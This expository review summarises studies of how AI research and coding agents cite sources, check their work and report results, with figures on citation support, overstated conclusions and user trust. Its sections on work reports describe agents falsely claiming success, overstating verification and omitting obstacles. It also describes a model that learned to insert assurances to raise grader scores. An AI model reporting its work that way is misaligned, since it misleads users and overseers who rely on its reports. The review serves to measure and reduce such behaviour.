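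A working link doesn't show that the model read the page, because search tools return a short extract with each result and a model can cite the page after seeing only that. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examined how two assistants with web search handled 65 research questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna opened 95 of the 496 pages it cited, or 19 percent. For the rest, it worked from extracts with a median length of 585 characters, or about 100 words. Claude Sonnet 5 opened 34 of the 1,458 pages it cited, or 2 percent, although this counts only explicit requests for a full page. In about two thirds of their reports, the assistants opened none of the pages they cited.

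*The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025) analyzed about 14,000 conversations with earlier search-enabled models and found that Gemini gave 34 percent of its responses, and GPT-4o 24 percent, without explicitly fetching any online content.

### Whether the page supports the sentence

Onweller and colleagues had 14 models write reports with citations on questions that required many sources. A program paired each sentence with its citation and retrieved the cited page. A language model then judged whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence and whether it supported the sentence's specific facts. The table gives results for seven of the models.

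| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who clicks a link and sees a page on the right topic has therefore learned little about whether the page supports the sentence. Newer models didn't always score higher on support. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 percentage points below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points below GPT-5.2.

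Onweller and colleagues call the last column factual accuracy, but it measures whether the cited page supports the sentence. A true sentence fails if the page doesn't contain the fact, or if the judge is uncertain. The method may also be too strict sometimes, because the program applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the preceding uncited sentences, though it may belong to only some of them. The researchers calibrated the judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts, but they don't report how often its verdicts matched human judgments.

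A long list of sources is a poor reason to trust a report, because models cited sources less accurately when they searched more. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of citations that supported the sentences they were attached to fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Nearly all the links still worked and led to relevant pages. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models confuse facts from different sources when they have too many to combine.

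Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, tested public products instead of setting up their own agents. They put 303 questions to nine search and research services and built two grids for each answer, with a row for every statement and a column for every source. In the citation grid, *C* is 1 where a statement cites a source and 0 elsewhere. In the support grid, *F* is 1 where a source supports a statement, whether or not the statement cites it. Two measures follow:

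$$\text{citation accuracy}=\frac{\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}F_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}}\qquad \text{citation thoroughness}=\frac{\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}F_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} F_{ij}}$$

Suppose an answer has seven citations, four of which point to a source that supports the statement, and the support grid contains ten 1s. Its citation accuracy is 4/7, or 57 percent, and its thoroughness is 4/10, or 40 percent. Accuracy is label precision, with the citation as the label and support as the verdict. Thoroughness is the share of the available support that the citations identify.

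In August 2025, GPT-5's citation accuracy was 79 percent in deep research mode but 31 percent in web search. A reader who learned to trust its citations in deep research mode would be badly misled in web search. The other research agents scored between 50 and 72 percent, although the paper reports Gemini's score as 50 percent in its table and 40 percent in its text.

Citation accuracy doesn't cover sentences without citations. Perplexity's research agent had a citation accuracy of 58 percent, yet 97.5 percent of its statements relevant to the question weren't supported by any source it listed. The figures are hard to reconcile unless most of its accurate citations were attached to statements that the judge, GPT-5, considered irrelevant. GPT-5's support verdicts had a correlation of 0.62 with human labels on 100 test cases, so small differences between products mean little.

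Even when a citation fails, the agent often did find the claim somewhere. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced errors through three open-source systems in which several agents pass notes to one another. They compared each sentence an agent wrote with the material it had received. They distinguished hallucinations, which nothing in the material supports, from three kinds of citation mistake: relying on a note that had no citation, leaving the citation out, and citing only some of the sources needed.

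In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7 percent of the errors in final reports came from the agent that assembles the report. About 31 percent of that agent's errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes. A bad citation is therefore a reason to check a claim but, like Basu's "Ungrounded" rating, weak evidence that the claim is false. Agents that summarized one document at a time made the fewest errors. In AI-Q, 3.8 percent of extracts from single documents omitted necessary context, while 62.0 percent of sentences in summaries of several documents contained an error. A model classified the errors, and its labels matched human labels on 76 percent of 50 sentences.

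### Whether the claim came from the page

Citation faithfulness is harder to test because a faithful citation and an unfaithful one can look identical. A model that remembers that Berlin is the capital of Germany may look for a page that agrees, and then cite the same page as a model that took the answer from it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful if the model retrieved the page, the page supports the statement, and the page had a causal effect on the statement. They call attaching a page afterward post-rationalization, and they designed a test for it:

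1. A model answers a question using five retrieved passages and cites them.
2. The researchers copy a few words from one of its cited statements and add them to the end of a different passage.
3. The model answers the same question again with the altered passage in its material.
4. The researchers check whether it now cites the altered passage for that statement.

The added words are fragments such as "Emperor penguin", which provide no evidence. If the citation moves to the altered passage, it was probably based on matching words rather than on where the model got the claim. Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a Cohere model designed for cited answers. The model cited the altered passage 12 percent of the time when it came from an unrelated document, and 57 percent of the time when it was a passage the model had marked as relevant but hadn't originally cited.

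Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about him. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still available.

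Khan and Bhuyan also added a control that the original test lacked by checking how often the model cites a passage without the added words. For relevant passages that the model hadn't cited, this rate is zero by design, so the added words account for the whole effect. The citation moved for 14.0, 9.1 and 14.8 percent of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9 percent on a set based on other web text. These rates are far below the 57 percent that Wallat and colleagues found, but the models and question sets differ, and Wallat and colleagues counted only runs in which the original statement reappeared.

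Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge a weakness in the test. The prompt told the model to answer only from the passages, and the altered passage does contain the added words, so the model may have cited it simply by following the prompt. The test also shows only how easily tampering can move a citation, and a citation that moves may have been faithful beforehand. The 57 percent figure is better evidence that one model's citations followed matching words than that 57 percent of its ordinary citations named the wrong source. Neither study tested a leading model from 2026.

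Training a model to find right answers doesn't seem to fix the problem. Khan and Bhuyan compared Qwen2.5-7B with three search agents that other researchers had trained from it by reinforcement learning. The reward depended on the final answer and, for one agent, on steps in its search, but never on the citation. None of the agents did detectably better than the original model, and one did slightly worse on one set. The study could reliably detect only differences of about 7 percentage points or more, and it gave the agents fixed passages instead of letting them search.

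If a reader checks the cited page and it supports the claim, how the model came up with the claim may not matter. It matters more when the reader treats the citation as evidence without checking, because a model that writes a claim first and then looks for a page that agrees can often find one that repeats its mistake. Suppose it finds a supporting page for 90 percent of its true claims and 45 percent of its false ones. The likelihood ratio is then 2, so a supporting citation only doubles the odds that the claim is true.

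### Answers backed by quotations

Requiring an exact quotation makes a citation easier to check, because a program can search for the words in the source. *Reading Is Not Leaking* (Al Ameen, 2026) tested whether this requirement also makes the answer reliable. The study gave four models the public records of 16 invented companies and asked 128 questions about each company, such as whether it was preparing a funding round. The models had to support their answers with exact quotations or state that the evidence was insufficient.

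An answer counted as quote-backed if all its quotations appeared word for word in the cited records. Excluding answers that the scoring program couldn't match to the key, 49 to 73 percent of quote-backed answers were right. The first column of the table below uses this measure. The last two columns count unmatched answers as not right, so that quote-backed answers can be compared with the same model's other answers.

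| Model | Quote-backed answers that were right | Right quote-backed answers that the quotation establishes | Right with exact quotations | Right without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 65% | 54 of 97 | 1 of 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56% | 3% | 98 of 204 | 87 of 141 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 50% | 27% | 156 of 397 | 56 of 111 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 49% | 30% | 90 of 233 | 58 of 74 |

For three of the four models, answers with exact quotations were right less often than the rest. Gemma's answers with exact quotations were right 39 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for its other answers. The mix of questions may explain this. The usual answer to many of them is "no", because few companies are being acquired at any given time. Companies seldom publish statements saying they aren't being acquired, so a model can often be right by guessing "no" without having anything to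 quote.

Even when an answer was right, the quotation was often barely relevant to it. In one example from the paper, a sentence about last year's accounts was quoted as evidence that the company wasn't preparing a funding round. The second column of the table comes from a blind audit of the citations. In 109 of 120 sampled cases, a second judge agreed with the first about whether the quotation established the answer.

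The models did better after Al Ameen added to the records 64 articles that stated many of the facts in plain prose. The share of quote-backed answers that were right rose to between 62 and 79 percent. Among those right answers, the quotation established the answer 90 percent of the time for Gemini and 48 percent for Llama. The original percentages therefore mainly reflect how these models behave when the evidence is missing, which is when a reader most needs a reliable label. Al Ameen also compared the models with his own analysis program. Of the 45 certified answers from his program that the scoring program could settle, 42 were right. However, his program certified an answer to fewer than 3 percent of the questions.

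### Conclusions that go beyond their sources

A report can cite real pages that support its sentences and still overstate the evidence. Suppose an agent finds ten trials of a drug, which worked in six and had no effect in four. The report states that "trials show the drug works" and cites three of the successful trials. A checker that compares the sentence with each cited trial will find support every time, but it will miss the four trials with no effect because the report doesn't cite them. The same problem can occur with a single source if the report repeats a good result from a paper's summary and leaves out conditions that appear twenty pages later.

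Singha Roy and colleagues call this smoothing and measure it in five steps:

1. A model extracts the report's main conclusions, usually four to eight, together with any hedges and limits the report attached to them.
2. A support agent reads every document that the report cites and collects evidence for each conclusion. A skeptic agent reads the same documents for evidence that contradicts, limits or qualifies it.
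3. A model lists the topics that bear on each conclusion, such as cost or performance on small samples, and merges duplicates.
4. A model sorts the evidence by topic, so that findings for and against the conclusion on the same point are side by side.
5. A judge scores the conclusion from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means no smoothing, 3 or more means that the conclusion is materially overstated, and 4 or more means severe smoothing. The few conclusions with a score of 5 include pure inventions.

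They tested seven systems on 125 questions from four datasets, chosen because good answers require combining many documents. Four systems were general assistants with web search: GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5.5. The other three were Gemini Deep Research and two open research agents, DR Tulu and QUEST. The table gives each system's lowest and highest result across the four datasets.

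| System | Materially overstated conclusions (3 or more) | Severely overstated conclusions (4 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 23–32% | 2–4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25–27% | 1–3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45–54% | 3–8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46–60% | 5–9% |
| QUEST | 55–73% | 12–23% |
| DR Tulu | 59–68% | 7–13% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% | 22–35% |

Every system overstated at least 22 percent of its conclusions on every dataset. One report claimed that a way of training models across several institutions "fundamentally resolves" the differences between their data while "strictly preserving" privacy. The cited documents showed that the method reduces both problems but eliminates neither. Another report concluded that combining three techniques for speeding up a model would keep delays under control. Each had worked in some settings, but no source had tested all three together. The tendency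 to leave out qualifications was stronger when a question asked which of two approaches was more promising, perhaps because this pushes the agent to pick a winner.

GPT-5-mini extracts the conclusions and evidence, and GPT-5 assigns the scores, so the results depend heavily on both models. To check GPT-5's scoring, two people scored 73 conclusions without knowing which system had written them. They gave the same score 58 percent of the time and were within one point of each other 96 percent of the time. GPT-5 matched one of them about as well, at 56 and 93 percent. But that person gave a score of 3 or more to only 62 percent of the conclusions that GPT-5 had scored that high, so the percentages of overstated conclusions may be too high. GPT-5 may also be biased toward the two systems with the best results, since all three are OpenAI models. A judge from another company would help rule this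 out. Neither problem is likely to explain the whole gap between 25 percent for Sol and about 90 percent for Gemini.

Singha Roy and colleagues found evidence that agents smooth partly because they don't read their sources. They had Luna and Sonnet 5 write their reports again under different conditions. In some runs they gave the model the full text of the documents it had originally cited, with web search turned off. In others they added instructions to match the strength of each claim to the evidence.

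| Condition | Luna, materially overstated | Sonnet 5, materially overstated |
|---|---|---|
| Original report | 29% | 61% |
| Instructions only | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents only | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Doing both removed more than half of the overstatement. In one case, the original report concluded that a learning system should protect old knowledge in a "soft and probabilistic" way, although its sources included successful methods that freeze that knowledge permanently. The new report recommended protecting old knowledge and listed both approaches. Instructions alone barely reduced Luna's overstatement, probably because the model was given only 100 words of most sources, which may not have included the qualifications.

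### What would make citations a usable label

A reader can't tell from a bare link which of these tests a citation has passed. A better citation would show separately whether the link worked on a given date, whether the model opened the page, which passage it relied on, and whether that passage supports the sentence. Programs can supply the first two from web requests and tool records, much as Basu's signed receipts do, and can confirm that a quoted passage exists. A judge other than the model that wrote the claim needs to decide whether the passage supports it. The judge should have more options than yes and no, and its developer should publish how often its judgments match people's.

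Developers can also reduce errors before the reader sees them. Hirsch and colleagues told AI-Q's report-writing agent not to use information without a citation, and replaced other agents' summaries with extracts from the original sources. Together these changes added about 5 percentage points to the share of claims that the cited sources supported, without lowering the quality of the reports. The gain was modest, but it didn't require training a new model.

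Conclusions that combine several sources need a different mark from facts taken from one page. Readers of a conclusion need to know how much of the evidence counts against it. Beside each main conclusion, a report could print the strongest contrary finding from its own sources, which is roughly what the skeptic agent collects. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) similarly calls for research agents whose claims people can audit one by one.

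The most important question for a reader is whether cited claims are true more often than uncited claims from the same system. Onweller and colleagues and *DeepTRACE* can't answer this because they measured whether sources supported the claims, not whether the claims were true. Al Ameen's counts allow a rough comparison, in which three models were right less often when they gave quotations, but the evidence needed to answer the questions was often missing. A fair test would take both kinds of claim from the same reports, have people check them against sources other than the cited ones, and compare claims of similar difficulty. If 80 percent of cited claims and 70 percent of uncited ones were true, about 300 independent claims of each kind would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Developers would have to repeat the test for each product mode and subject, since GPT-5's citation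 accuracy more than doubled between web search and deep research.

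## Whether "verified" in an agent's report means the work is right

After changing a program, an AI agent usually writes a short report, such as "I fixed the login bug and verified that it works." The person who assigned the task may read nothing else. "Verified" can mislead that person if the agent never ran a check that could support the claim, or if it ran one that missed an error. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, makes a similar distinction between whether a check ran properly on the right version of the work and whether it can tell good work from bad. A log of the agent's commands can reveal a missing check, and signed tool receipts make such a log hard to forge, but if a check ran and missed an error, the log will only show that the check passed.

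### Claims that no check supports

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, randomly sampled 500 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between developers and coding agents that the developers agreed to publish. They selected one work report per session where they could and kept the 435 that fell within their scope. One author compared the claims in each report with the record of what the agent had done up to that point, and another checked the results. They called a claim unfaithful if the record contradicted it or if it went beyond what the record established. They did not call a claim unfaithful just because the agent hadn't run a test.

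Of the 435 reports, 162 (37 percent) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more. The accuracy scores that Yang and colleagues give for an automatic detector imply that about 480 of 2,356 individual claims, or one in five, were unfaithful. The label precision of an ordinary claim in these reports was therefore about 80 percent, measured by whether the claim was supported rather than whether it was true.

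To find out what kinds of unfaithful claims agents make, the researchers used a separate set of 339 claims. In each case, a user had challenged the claim and the agent had then admitted that it was wrong or unsupported.

| Kind of claim | Share of the 339 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | "Done", when the agent had sent its changes to the wrong copy of the project |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | 14 pending tasks, when the list contained 10 |
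| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | A suspected cause of silent audio, stated as the established cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | "Deployed and healthy", when the health result was for the previous version |

Some claims belong to more than one category, so the shares add up to over 100 percent. These shares may differ from those among all unfaithful claims, because users notice some kinds more easily than others.

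Agents seldom invented work. Only 13 of the 339 claims misstated which actions the agent had taken or when, and 21 misreported the result of a check. More often, the agent had done something real but narrower than it claimed. In one session, an agent tested whether a plugin would start, using a simple stand-in for the program it was meant to work with. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but the plugin hung the next time the user tried it. The agent that sent its changes to the wrong place had first passed 225 tests, and genuine results like these make a false claim beside them more convincing.

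The automatic detector, FaithDetector, uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the agent's record. Its instructions list the patterns that the researchers had found in the 339 claims. It caught 87 percent of the unfaithful claims, and 91 percent of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the researchers gave the same model the same material but only asked it to find unfaithful claims, those figures were 60 and 79 percent. FaithDetector's macro-F1, which combines the two measures and averages the result over faithful and unfaithful claims, was 93.1 percent, compared with 80.4 percent for the simpler prompt. Both the patterns and the test reports came from SWE-chat, so the detector may do worse on companies' private projects. It was also sometimes too strict. For example, it flagged a claim that an installation command had created a file because the agent hadn't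 looked for the file afterward, although the command normally creates it.

An earlier study, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), used a language model to search 20,574 coding sessions for episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or objected to its work. In 22.6 percent of the 16,118 episodes it found, the agent had misreported its own work. This share rose between February 2025 and April 2026, while the number of episodes per user message fell. The rise may partly reflect a shift toward command-line tools, where misreporting made up a larger share of episodes than in code editors. Within each type of tool, the increase was not statistically significant. The method misses every false report that the developer believed.

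*PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (Lei and Lei, 2026) is a much smaller case study of ten announcements on the researchers' own multi-agent platform, each saying that a particular file now contained a fix. The researchers could not confirm four of the ten in the named file. But two of those four fixes were in other files, one was in a folder outside the search, and the researchers could not reproduce their own negative result for the fourth. The study is therefore better evidence of careless descriptions than of invented fixes. It is also weak evidence of how AI agents report when left alone, because one of the researchers operated the account that made the announcements. With only ten claims, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share confirmed runs from 26 to 88 percent.

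### What a passed check is worth

Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, measured how often agents' checks miss errors. They studied terminal agents, which work by typing commands into a computer's text interface. Ten models attempted the 89 tasks in a benchmark called TerminalBench 2.1 three times each. The researchers then analyzed each run in three steps:

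1. Three language models read the record of the run and marked the point at which the agent first had a complete solution, whether or not it was right.
2. The same models identified the agent's first round of checks on that solution and recorded whether it revealed an error.
3. The researchers replayed the agent's commands up to the marked point in a fresh environment and ran the benchmark's official test on the solution.

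The agents checked 99.5 percent of their complete solutions, although their basic instructions didn't tell them to. When a check revealed an error, the solution really was faulty 92.7 percent of the time. When a check found no error, the solution was correct only 51.5 percent of the time. (These figures are averages across the ten models.)

The low value of a pass may seem odd, because correct solutions passed the agents' checks about 90 percent of the time and faulty ones only about 39 percent of the time. The explanation is the base rate, since only 32 percent of the first solutions were correct. If *a* is the share of solutions that are correct, then

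$$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{0.90\,a}{0.90\,a+0.39\,(1-a)}$$

The check passes about 90 percent of correct solutions and 39 percent of faulty ones, so a pass multiplies the odds that the work is right by about 2.3 (the likelihood ratio), whatever the odds were before. If an agent produces 100 solutions and 30 are correct, about 27 correct solutions and 27 faulty ones pass, so a solution that passes has a 50 percent chance of being right. If 80 are correct, about 72 correct solutions and 8 faulty ones pass, and the chance rises to 90 percent.

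A failed check is evidence that a solution is faulty, because faulty solutions fail about 61 percent of the time and correct ones about 10 percent.

| Share of solutions that are correct | Chance that a solution is correct after a pass | Chance that it is faulty after a failed check |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 98% |
| 30% | 50% | 93% |
| 50% | 70% | 86% |
| 80% | 90% | 60% |
| 95% | 98% | 24% |

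Results for individual models follow this pattern closely.

| Model | First solutions that were correct | Faulty solutions that the check caught | Passed solutions that were correct | Error results that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12% | 70% | 30% | 99% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 21% | 66% | 42% | 96% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32% | 63% | 54% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41% | 49% | 56% | 89% |
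| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 50% | 64% | 87% |
| Opus 4.8 | 49% | 58% | 67% | 85% |

A solution that passes a model's own checks is more likely to be right if the model is stronger, because a stronger model's work is right more often, even though its checks may be worse at catching errors. GPT-5.5 caught only half of its faulty solutions, while Qwen3.5-9B caught 70 percent. Perhaps a strong model's remaining errors are too subtle for simple checks to reveal. If 80 percent of a model's solutions were correct and half of the faulty ones passed, a solution that passed would still have an 88 percent chance of being right.

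Checks miss so much partly because many kinds of command count as a check. Luo and colleagues included any attempt to get outside evidence about the solution, even listing a folder to see whether a file exists. A file with the wrong contents passes that check as easily as one with the right contents. Agents also choose their own tests, so an agent that has misunderstood a task is likely to build the misunderstanding into its test, which the faulty solution then passes. In the example with 30 correct solutions, passing a second check would raise the chance of being right from 50 to 70 percent if the checks were independent. But a second test that shares the first one's misunderstanding adds little evidence.

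Other checks are far stronger. In one run, an agent had to complete a mathematical proof and compile it with Coq, a program that checks every step. Coq rejected the first version because it contained a mistake, and the agent fixed it. Faulty proofs almost never compile, so a pass from Coq is strong evidence that the proof is valid. An agent's report would be more useful if it named the check, because "verified by compiling the proof" deserves much more trust than "verified by listing the folder".

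These figures apply to the agent's first round of checks, and agents usually kept working after finding an error. They repaired about half of the faulty solutions that their checks had caught. By the end of the runs, the average share of correct solutions had risen from 32 to 57 percent, which is how often a report of "done and verified" would have been right if every run had ended with one. The final share ranged from 27 percent for Qwen3.5-9B to 79 percent for GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2. In a similar example from Jarmak, a model submitted work in all of its trials, but only 44 percent of the submissions passed an outside test.

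Training can improve how agents check and repair their work. Luo and colleagues had small models produce a first solution, then a stronger model take over to check and fix it. They trained the small models on the stronger model's part of the successful runs. Final success rose by 10 to 17 percentage points, depending on the model, partly because the first solutions also improved. With a higher success rate, work reported as "verified" is more likely to be right even if the checks get no better.

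### Assurances and admissions

Agents' reports that they failed or finished only part of a task appear to be more trustworthy than their assurances of success. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build or improve other agents according to written requirements. For two of the three kinds of task, they compared the coding agents' final reports with those agents' commands, files and test feedback.

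| Final report | Number | Number that the records contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| Asserted completion | 40 | 9 |
| Admitted partial completion or failure | 21 | 0 |

If the nine contradictions had been spread at random over the 61 reports, all nine would have fallen among the assurances only about 1.6 percent of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The true contradiction rate for admissions may still be above zero, because the 95 percent confidence interval for zero contradictions in 21 reports extends to 16 percent.

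In four of the nine assurances, the models vouched for code that had never been run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that its finished program produced the required output on both sample cases, but the final file differed from every version the model had run. In another run, Qwen3.6 called its work complete and validated one round after the feedback showed a score of 5 out of 100 on both samples.

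The nine contradictions are a minimum count of misleading assurances. Wang and colleagues counted a report as unsupported only if the agent's own records contradicted it, so a report from an agent that passed its sample cases but failed on new ones was not counted. Such failures were common. In tasks that required building an agent from scratch, the finished agents averaged 11 out of 100 on cases the builders had not seen.

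Part of the asymmetry arises because "everything works" is false if any part fails, while "some of this may not work" is hard to contradict. Incentives probably matter too. An agent that expects credit for finishing has a reason to say the work is done even when it isn't, but little reason to report a failure that didn't happen.

The reliability of a pass or an error report also depends on the base rate of correct solutions. In the terminal study, error results were right much more often than passes, but most first solutions were faulty. When 80 percent of solutions are correct, the order reverses, and a pass is right 90 percent of the time while a failed check is right only 60 percent of the time (see the table of base rates). The tasks in *AgentSWE* were so hard that an admission of partial failure would nearly always be true. On easy tasks, an agent that reports a problem may have misread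 a harmless warning, so a person who discards its work at once could lose a good solution.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) analyzed 9,876 simulated customer service conversations in which agents from eight model families handled requests such as refunds and flight changes. The simulator's database showed whether each agent had done what the task required. The agents succeeded in most conversations but failed in 1,730. In 616 of these failures, the agent's last message claimed success, for instance by saying that a refund had gone through. In 753, the agent acknowledged that it couldn't finish or handed the customer to a person, and the rest were ambiguous. The share of failures that ended in a false claim of success ranged from 13 percent for GPT-5.2 to 79 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In its written reasoning, the Qwen model often argued that an action must have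 worked instead of checking whether it had.

Even so, most assurances in these conversations were probably true. If the agents claimed success in all 8,146 conversations where they succeeded, 93 percent of their success claims were right. An agent can therefore report more than a third of its failures as successes and still seem trustworthy to someone who sees only its overall record.

False claims of success were much rarer where someone other than the agent could check the work. They made up 45 to 48 percent of failures in the airline and retail conversations, where only the agent could change the records. The share was 3 percent in the telecom conversations, where the simulated customer could inspect the device and confirm whether a repair had worked. Advani warns that telecom was the only setting with such a check, so some other feature of the tasks may explain the difference.

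### Problems that a report leaves out

A report can also mislead without containing a false sentence. Suppose a user asks for six changes and a missing file prevents the last one. If the agent accurately describes the other five and doesn't mention the file, the user will probably assume that all six are in place, and a detector that checks each claim against the record may find nothing wrong.

In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reports that its two new models scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. So a user can't assume that nothing went wrong just because a model admits no problems, even if the admissions it does make are reliable.

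### How graders can reinforce assurances

Developers often use one language model to grade another's work, and can train agents on those grades. If the grader treats a confident report as evidence of success, training will reward confident reporting as well as good work, or instead of it.

Advani tested whether graders make this mistake. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, read customer service conversations and judged whether the agent had completed the task. Even the best combination of model and instructions separated false claims of success from real successes with an AUROC of only 0.64. Giving the graders the full task requirements didn't help. Among failed conversations, the graders consistently rated those that ended in a false assurance as more successful than those that ended in an honest admission. The AUROC for this comparison was between 0.18 and 0.30, where 0.5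 would mean no preference.

A simple program that counted words and phrases did better, with an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks outside its training data. But it had learned the vocabulary of particular businesses, and its AUROC fell to about 0.7 when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. Rewriting honest admissions in a confident style changed the verdict in 20 to 25 percent of cases, for both the program and the language models. The graders in this study were mostly models from 2024 and 2025. FaithDetector's results suggest that a newer model can do much better when instructed to compare each claim with the record.

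Training can favor false assurances when the grader misses some of them. Suppose that an agent has failed a task, and that the grader catches 60 percent of false assurances. A false assurance earns 1 point if the grader misses it and 0 if the grader catches it, and an honest admission of failure earns 0. The false assurance then earns 0.4 points on average, so training favors it over the admission. If the grader also subtracts 1 point for each false assurance it catches, the average falls to 0.4 − 0.6, or −0.2, and training favors the admission. With a penalty of *c* points, admitting failure scores higher on average when the grader catches more than 1/(1 + *c*) of false assurances.

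If a grader runs hidden tests and ignores the agent's report, false assurances in the report neither raise nor lower the score. Stated confidence likewise had no effect under the right-or-wrong reward that Damani and colleagues replaced. Tang and colleagues suggest that current rewards may favor working code and responses that sound complete, because honest reporting is harder to measure. This would fit the trend in their data, in which misreporting grew as a share of the problems while faulty code shrank. They didn't examine how any of the agents were trained, so this explanation is a hypothesis.

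Yang and colleagues cite a case in which training did teach a model to exploit its grader. In the Qwen-AgentWorld project, a model learned to predict what a computer environment would return after an agent's action. It began adding assurances of success to its predictions, which raised the grader's scores without making the predictions more accurate. But assurance alone isn't always enough. In another experiment they cite, persuasive answers that contained nothing about the task won less than 1 percent of comparisons against a strong model's answers. Assurances may be most effective when they accompany real work that is hard to check, as they do in most of the unfaithful reports from SWE-chat.

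Yang and colleagues propose scoring the report separately from the work. An evaluator would write three reports on the same piece of work: one that overstates the result, one accurate and one too cautious. All three should get the same score for the work, and the accurate report should get the highest score for reporting. The cautious report is included because a grader that punishes only false claims would teach agents to report as little as possible. In one session, an agent claimed to have added an explanatory pop-up in seven places, but one of them still lacked it. Withdrawing the whole claim would remove the error, but the user would no longer know which places the agent had updated.

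## Whether readers rely on labels only as far as they are accurate

A reader who sees "verified" beside a claim may decide not to check it. If the label is wrong, the reader misses an error they might have caught in an unlabeled answer. A partly accurate label could therefore do more harm than no label.

Whether relying on labels lets more errors through depends on how much the reader would have checked anyway. The sorting model in the example of 100 claims made 22 errors, 5 of them in claims tagged "verified". If a reader checks every claim except those tagged "verified", and a check always reveals an error, the reader misses 5 errors. Without labels, a reader who checks a random share *s* of the claims misses 22(1 − *s*) errors on average, so the labels let more errors through only if the reader would otherwise have checked more than 77 percent of the claims. With the flat model, which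 has 11 errors under "verified", the threshold falls to 50 percent. With the all-verified model, a reader who relies on the labels checks nothing, so the labels let more errors through on average for anyone who would otherwise have checked any claims.

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI chatbots at least once a month. Of these, 14 said they always verified the answers, 39 said they never did, and the rest said they sometimes did. If these reports are roughly right, most readers would lose little by relying on labels as good as the sorting model's, but a lawyer or fact-checker who would otherwise have checked every claim could lose a lot.

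### Confident labels on wrong answers

Warren and colleagues also ran an experiment on how labels affect what people believe. In June 2025, they showed each of 5,151 US adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question. The question was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some participants saw a correct answer and others saw a wrong one, such as advice to water the plant every day or a starting dose five times too high. The screenshot had no indicator of reliability or one of these five:

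- a label reading high or low confidence
- the same information in a more prominent chat bubble
- a confidence of 85 or 30 percent
- icons of sources
- icons of sources with confident or doubtful wording, such as "Plant experts agree"

Participants rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. Among those shown a confidence level in some form, answers marked high confidence averaged 3.77 and those marked low confidence averaged 3.62. Correct answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so a high-confidence label raised ratings about as much as being correct did.

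The researchers found no interaction between confidence and correctness, which means they found no sign that readers discounted a confident label on a wrong answer. If the two effects simply add up, the four averages would be roughly these:

| Answer | Low confidence shown | High confidence shown |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 3.54 | 3.69 |
| Correct | 3.70 | 3.85 |

The experiment assigned labels without regard to correctness, so participants were responding to labels that carried no information about accuracy. If a chatbot's labels always matched its correctness, the gap in perceived accuracy between right and wrong answers would double, from about 0.15 to 0.31. If the labels were always reversed, the gap would vanish, and a wrong answer with a confident label would seem as accurate as a correct answer with a doubtful one.

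These effects are small. The label moved ratings by a sixth of the standard deviation of individual ratings, which was about 0.9. Readers still rated low-confidence answers well above the middle of the scale, which suggests that such a warning does little to stop people from believing an answer.

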